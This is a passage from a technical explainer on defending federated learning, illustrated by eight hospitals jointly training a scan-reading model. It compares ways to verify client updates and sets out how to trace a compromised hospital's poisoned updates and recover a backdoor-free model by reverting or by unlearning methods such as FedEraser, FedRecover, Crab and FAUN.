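The most common input check is a *norm bound*, which limits the size of an update by requiring $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert \le B$. It keeps an attacker from enlarging an update to install a backdoor in one round. With eight equally weighted hospitals and a bound that allows only updates of normal size, the attack takes at least eight rounds, and the other hospitals' training may undo part of it meanwhile. An attacker can still succeed by sending small updates over many rounds.

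A coordinator that can read the updates can compute their size in a fraction of a second, without any proof. Secure aggregation hides the updates from the coordinator, so clients have to prove their size. In ACORN, this took a client 3.9 seconds for a small digit model and 76 seconds for ResNet-20, an image model with about 270,000 weights. Each proof was only about 2 KB. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a hospital would need about two hours for its model's 25 million weights, which fits into a six-hour round.

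In *zkFL*, a typical proof of aggregation by the coordinator, clients send their updates with signed commitments. The coordinator averages the updates, combines the commitments, and proves that the average matches the combined commitments and that every signature is valid. For 32 clients and ResNet-50, which is about as large as the hospitals' model, the proof took 55 minutes to make and 27 to check. Each client also had to upload about 491 MB of extra data per round. A TEE is far faster. A system by Kalapaaking and colleagues combined the updates of 40 clients for another large image model in 2.7 seconds, but everyone who relies on the result has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

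The eight hospitals have a simpler option if they don't use secure aggregation. An auditor they all trust can download the round's updates, at most 800 MB, and recompute the average. An ordinary computer can add up the 200 million numbers in about a second. The auditor has to add them in the same order as the coordinator to get the same hash, and has to protect the updates as carefully as the coordinator does.

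A proof of full training establishes more about a client than any other check, but it also requires the most computation. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving one training step takes about 100 times as much work as proving one prediction. They cite a 2024 system that needed 6 to 22 minutes to prove each step for medium-sized image models. If hospital 3 trains in batches of 32, one pass through its 20,000 scans takes 625 steps, and proving them at that rate would take between 2.6 and 9.5 days. Systems built for federated learning have so far proved complete training only for very small models, such as a network that sorts iris flowers by species.

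Practical training proofs may come sooner for hospitals that only adapt an existing model. They can use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is much less to prove. Rizzini and colleagues point to work from 2025 that used LoRA to prove the fine-tuning of large language models. The same proof covered the origin of the data and the round number with almost no added overhead.

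| Method | What it establishes | What can still get through | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound (ACORN) | The hidden update is not too large | Small poisoned updates; made-up updates | 76 s per client for 270,000 weights |
| Policy proof (PoCoFL) | The client's model has a low error on the committed data | Backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact; invented data | 80 s per client for four small images |
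| Proof of aggregation (zkFL) | The global model is the average of the listed updates | Any poisoned update on the list | 55 min for the coordinator, 27 min to check |
| Proof of full training | The update came from the agreed program and the committed data | Falsely labelled or invented data | 6 to 22 min per training step |
| Signed step records (VerifiableFL) | Approved code ran at every step, on matching inputs | Data poisoned before training; physical attacks on the processor | 5 to 11% slower training |

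A radiologist can check whether the labels on a hospital's scans are right, which none of these methods can do. If hospital 3 has committed to its dataset scan by scan, an auditor can pick 60 entries at random and have a radiologist from another institution examine those scans on site. The commitment stops the hospital from swapping in correctly labeled scans for the visit. If 5% of the labels are false, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a subtle backdoor that needs only one false label in a thousand, the chance falls to about 6%.

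## Tracing a compromise and returning to a sound model

In round 120, the coordinator refused hospital 6's update because it started from version 118 instead of 119. Suppose an engineer at the hospital investigates and finds an intruder on the training machine. The oldest traces of the intrusion date from almost nine days earlier, shortly before round 85. The intruder could use the hospital's signing key from then on, so nobody can tell which of the hospital's updates since then are genuine. The hospital's monitor raised no alarm because it ran on the same machine, where the intruder had also edited the list of sent updates that the monitor checks against.

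### The first day

The coordinator stops the training, copies the log and the stored files to a separate machine, and revokes hospital 6's key. The revocation has to take effect from round 85 rather than from the day the compromise was discovered. Hospital 6's signatures from before round 85 remain good evidence because witnesses countersigned their log entries at the time. If the hospital kept other keys on the same machine as the revoked key, such as keys for signing releases, it has to replace those too.

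The engineer can then use the lineage records to find the affected models:

```
affected = updates signed with hospital 6's key since round 85
repeat until nothing new turns up:
    add each version whose average includes an affected update
    add each update that started from an affected version
    add each model that someone adapted from an affected version
```

This search finds all 36 versions from 85 to 120. The coordinator refused hospital 6's update in round 120, but version 120 is still included because the other seven hospitals trained from version 119. Those seven sent 252 updates over the 36 rounds, and only their seven updates from round 85 started from a clean model.

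If all hospitals train synchronously, the search returns everything produced since the theft. It is more useful in asynchronous training, where some updates may have started from older, clean versions. The search depends on hospitals recording the models they adapt for their own patients, since those never pass through the coordinator.

If clinics have been using version 100 on patients, the coordinator can use their signed confirmations to identify which clinics to warn. Each clinic has to stop using the model and search its usage logs for the scans that version 100 processed, so that a radiologist can check them again.

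### Why subtracting the bad updates is not enough

The coordinator has a record of every update signed by hospital 6 and the weight each one was given. It could subtract them all from version 120 in a few seconds, but the result would not be the model that the other hospitals would have trained without hospital 6.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. An honest hospital's scans fit best when the weight is 8, and each of its updates moves the weight halfway there. The coordinator averages the honest update with one from the intruder.

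- Round 1: the honest hospital sends +4 and the intruder sends +20. The average is +12, so the weight becomes 12.
- Round 2: the weight is now too high, so the honest hospital sends −2. The coordinator refuses the intruder's update, and the weight becomes 10.

The intruder's update added half of 20, so subtracting that contribution leaves 10 − 10 = 0. The honest update from round 1 was also halved. If the coordinator counts it in full, the result is 4 − 2 = 2. Without the intruder, the honest hospital would have sent +4 and then +2, and the weight would be 6.

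The error comes from the −2, which the honest hospital sent to correct the intruder's damage. Once that damage is gone, the correction pushes the weight the wrong way. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls this effect forward coupling. Each round starts from a model that already contains information from every client.

In a real network the errors add up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues rebuilt an image classifier from the remaining clients' stored updates without adjusting them, and its accuracy was 40.8%, compared with about 57% after full retraining. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, tried the same method after poisoning attacks, and the rebuilt models did little better than guessing.

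### Returning to version 84

Version 84 is the last model from before the theft. The hospitals can publish its weights as version 121 and train from there. Repeating the 36 lost rounds at six hours each takes nine days and ends at version 157. Retraining from the beginning would take 120 rounds, or 30 days. It would also discard 84 good rounds, so it makes sense only if the hospitals doubt the date of the theft.

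This method needs only one 100 MB file, if the coordinator kept it. A coordinator that saves only every tenth model would have to return to version 80 and repeat 40 rounds, which takes one more day. It could instead recompute version 84 by averaging the stored updates from round 84.

Hospital 6 can rejoin once it has a rebuilt machine and a new key, and the new model will then also learn from its patients' data. The intruder may have changed the hospital's scans or labels, so it should first compare them with a backup from before round 85. Most research on recovery assumes that the client was malicious from the start, and removes all its contributions. Here the hospital's honest contributions up to round 84 can stay in the model.

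Besides the nine days, returning to a sound model uses up more of the privacy budget if the federation uses differential privacy, because training rounds are repeated. Clinics also need a way to read scans until the retraining is done. The hospitals can test version 84 and approve it if it is good enough, or radiologists can read the scans without a model.

### Rebuilding the model from stored updates

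Researchers have looked for methods faster than retraining, mainly for federations with many clients or long training runs. Most of these methods adjust stored updates before reusing them.

**FedEraser**, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, starts again from the initial model. In each round, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model. The coordinator takes the direction from this new update $\hat{U}$ and the length from the stored one $U$:

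$$\tilde{U} = \lVert U \rVert \, \frac{\hat{U}}{\lVert \hat{U} \rVert}$$

In the example with one weight, the stored update from round 2 is −2, so its length is 2. The rebuilt weight is 4, and brief training shows that it should go up. The adjusted update is therefore +2, and the weight becomes 6. The stored length is exactly right here, but it usually won't be.

FedEraser saves time by storing updates only every second round and having clients train half as long. In tests with 20 clients and four datasets, it was roughly four times as fast as retraining, and its accuracy was 0.6% lower on average. Liu and colleagues tested whether the model had forgotten an ordinary client's data, but didn't test the removal of a backdoor. They also found that storing updates less often left more of the removed client's influence in the model.

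**FedRecover** asks even less of the clients, because the coordinator estimates most of their new updates itself. If a client sent update $\bar{g}$ when the model was $\bar{w}$, its update for the rebuilt model $\hat{w}$ is approximately

$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + H(\hat{w} - \bar{w}),$$

where $H$ describes how the update changes as the weights change. In the example, the honest hospital's update falls by half a unit for each unit that the weight rises, so $H = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. It sent −2 at a weight of 12, so at a weight of 4 it would send $-2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 12) = +2$, which is correct.

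For a model with 25 million weights, $H$ would have 625 trillion entries. FedRecover approximates its effect from a few rounds in which the clients compute real updates. By default, these are the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. A client also computes a real update whenever its estimated update looks implausibly large.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with up to 100 clients and 2,000 rounds. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients had installed a backdoor that always worked. After recovery, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model misread 7% of the digits. Full retraining gave the same results, but recovery took the clients 88% less work. Recovery still worked about as well as retraining when the federation had overlooked some of the attackers, except when it used federated averaging and had missed at least 40% of them.

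The eight hospitals would gain almost nothing from FedRecover. Over 120 rounds, its default schedule requires real updates in 34 rounds, while retraining from version 84 takes 36. FedRecover was designed for devices such as phones, but it requires several new updates from each remaining client, and a phone that took part once may no longer be reachable. The operator of a phone fleet can instead return to a saved model and continue training with whichever phones are available.

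*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes **Crab**, which adjusts updates in the same way as FedEraser but stores fewer of them and doesn't go all the way back to the start of training. The coordinator keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, from those rounds, the updates of the 70% of clients that contributed most. After an attack, it estimates how strongly the malicious clients influenced each stored model and returns to the latest one for which that estimate is below a limit.

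In a test with 20 clients, half of them malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits had dropped to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, and retraining raised it to 93.3%. In a medical model, that gap of five percentage points would be hard to accept if nine days of retraining could close it.

### Repairing the current model

The hospitals could also keep version 120 and try to remove the damage. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, FAUN. The coordinator averages each attacker's last ten updates. It then uses a small clean dataset to find the direction near that average that would harm the model most, and subtracts the result from the model in each of the first ten rounds. Meanwhile, the honest clients continue training.

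FAUN can use subtraction because training continues afterwards. In the example, subtraction left the weight at 0, but further honest updates would bring it to 4, 6 and 7, and eventually close to 8. In a real network, recovery is less certain, because many different settings of the weights fit the honest hospitals' scans equally well, and some of them may still contain the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues compared FAUN with the other methods on handwritten digits. Six of 20 clients had installed a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time.

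| Method | Backdoor works | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

FedRecover and FedEraser were slower than the retraining they were meant to replace. FedEraser was slower partly because Zhao and colleagues ran it for all 200 rounds, when it normally saves time by skipping every second one. FedRecover reduces the clients' work but adds a lot of computation for the coordinator. Jiang and colleagues also measured longer rounds for FedRecover than for retraining.

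The comparison also favours FAUN because the experiment used a known trigger, a white square in the corner of the image, which made it possible to measure whether the backdoor still worked. The hospitals don't know what trigger Hospital 6's intruder used, if any, so a repaired version 120 might pass every test they can think of and still contain a backdoor. Version 84 doesn't have this problem, because the intruder never influenced it.

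Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FedCARE* that the usual training after a removal can undo the repair by pushing the model back towards its earlier state. They let the remaining clients train only the final layer, and filter out any part of the combined update that points towards that state. Their removal step requires the original data from the client concerned, which an intruder won't provide. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues also rely on the client's cooperation in a 2022 paper, also titled *Federated Unlearning*. Their method needs 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining, but the departing client first has to reverse its own training, so it suits a hospital that leaves on good terms.

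Cao and colleagues also tried the simplest repair, training the poisoned model further on clean data held by the server. This method needed about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover on handwritten digits, and it did much worse if those images had a different mix of digits from the clients' data.

Most of these experiments involve more clients than the hospital federation has. *f-FUM* (2026) comes closer, using federations of 5 and 10 clients with one corrupted client in each, but its models classified only about half of the test inputs correctly even before the removal.

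The next table applies the methods to the hospitals' 120 rounds. The storage figures assume 100 MB per update or model.

| Method | What the coordinator must have kept | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The initial model and settings | 30 days |
| Return to version 84 | One model, 0.1 GB | 9 days; the date of the theft must be right |
| FedEraser | Updates from every second round, 48 GB | No published backdoor test by its inventors |
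| FedRecover | All updates and models, 108 GB | Almost as many real rounds as returning to version 84 |
| Crab | Selected updates, about 40 GB, and the models from those rounds | Lower accuracy |
| FAUN | Hospital 6's last ten updates, 1 GB, and a clean dataset | Nobody can confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone |

The eight hospitals should return to version 84. Approximate recovery becomes more attractive if a training run takes months, if no sound model survives, or if some hospitals have since left and can't repeat their part. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* estimates updates much as FedRecover does, and it lets clients stop sending updates after a short initial phase, so its recovery scheme might help when hospitals have left. But the coordinator must still have the old updates, and keeping them is a privacy risk.

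### If nobody knows when the theft happened

An intruder may have deleted the traces that would show when the break-in happened. Cao and colleagues start from the initial model because the server doesn't know when the attack began.

Hospital 6 can narrow down the date of the compromise if it keeps copies of its updates on a different machine. It compares their hashes with the log, and the first entry without a matching copy is the first false update. The key may have leaked earlier, but it did not harm the model until someone used it. This comparison misses an intruder who poisoned the training data before the hospital made its copies. In that case, the hospital needs a backup of the scans and labels that it can show is clean.

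If the engineers know the trigger, they should test it on all 120 stored versions instead of using binary search, because a backdoor can fade in later rounds and return after another attack.

Crab's measure of influence can suggest a starting point too, but it assumes the client was malicious all along. The method would count Hospital 6's honest updates as harmful, so it would probably go back further than necessary. It also treats any update the coordinator didn't store as harmless, which is risky with a subtle backdoor.

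When in doubt, the hospitals should choose the earlier model. Returning to version 60 instead of 84 takes six more days, but starting even one round too late may preserve the backdoor. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a slightly later starting point barely changed the accuracy, but a much later one reduced it noticeably because the attack had already affected the model.

### If secure aggregation hid the updates

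With secure aggregation, the coordinator can still trace hospital 6's participation and return to version 84. It can't use FedEraser, FedRecover, Crab or FAUN, because they all need readable individual updates.

The other seven hospitals can help examine a suspicious round if they kept their own updates. They run secure aggregation again on those seven updates and give the total to an auditor. The auditor subtracts it from the round's original total, which leaves the update sent in hospital 6's name. Nobody learns any other hospital's update.

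Some systems let a client remove its own contribution in encrypted form. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a departing device encrypts its past contributions and the server subtracts them without reading them. *EFU* (2025) also hides from the server that a removal is taking place. Both methods need the client's cooperation, and hospital 6 may not have copies of what the intruder sent. Hidden removals would also leave a gap in the lineage records that an investigator needs.

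*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) relies on automatic reversion instead. Clients report how well the new model performs on their own data, and the server returns to the last approved model if performance drops too far. In the paper's experiments, training sometimes failed to recover by itself after a severe attack, even when many earlier rounds had gone well. Like PoCoFL's limit on the error, this check catches crude sabotage but would probably miss a well-made backdoor.

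### If someone stole the coordinator's release key

Someone who steals the coordinator's release key can sign false models without poisoning any updates. If the five hospitals do not co-sign releases, every release since the theft is suspect.

The hospitals first replace the key and then check the models. For each round since the theft, an auditor averages the stored updates and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published weights. For 36 rounds this means reading about 29 GB, which takes minutes. If every hash matches, the averages are correct and the federation may not have to retrain. If version 97 is the first that doesn't match, the hospitals return to version 96. The auditor also has to check the training programs in those releases, because a forged program could have produced harmful updates that the coordinator averaged correctly.

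A false model that the thief sent to one clinic and never published won't be in the log. Clinics therefore have to report the hash of the model they run, preferably by a route that doesn't pass through the coordinator.

Returning to an old model can't undo any theft of updates or signing keys. The thief may have sent different models to different hospitals to extract their updates, and those hospitals should treat the updates as stolen. A false training program could also have copied the hospitals' own signing keys, so each hospital that ran such a program has to examine its machine before it trains again.

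### What to rehearse

A federation can practise most of this in a day, before the first real round and again about once a year:

- **Revoke a key.** Revoke a test client's key and confirm that the coordinator refuses its next update. Find out who may order this at night.
- **Trace an update.** Pick an old update at random and list every version it influenced and every site that runs one.
- **Restore an old model.** Fetch it from the archive, check its hash and signatures, and run it on the shared test scans. The software it needs may no longer install.
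- **Publish a reversion.** Send old weights to test clients under a new version number, and time how long it takes until the last one confirms.
- **Recompute a round.** Average the stored updates and compare the hash. A mismatch usually means that someone forgot to fix the order of addition.
- **Train without one hospital.** Run a few rounds with seven and measure the accuracy for the kinds of patients that only the eighth treats.
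- **Replace the release key.** This takes five people with offline keys. Try it on a Saturday, without warning them.
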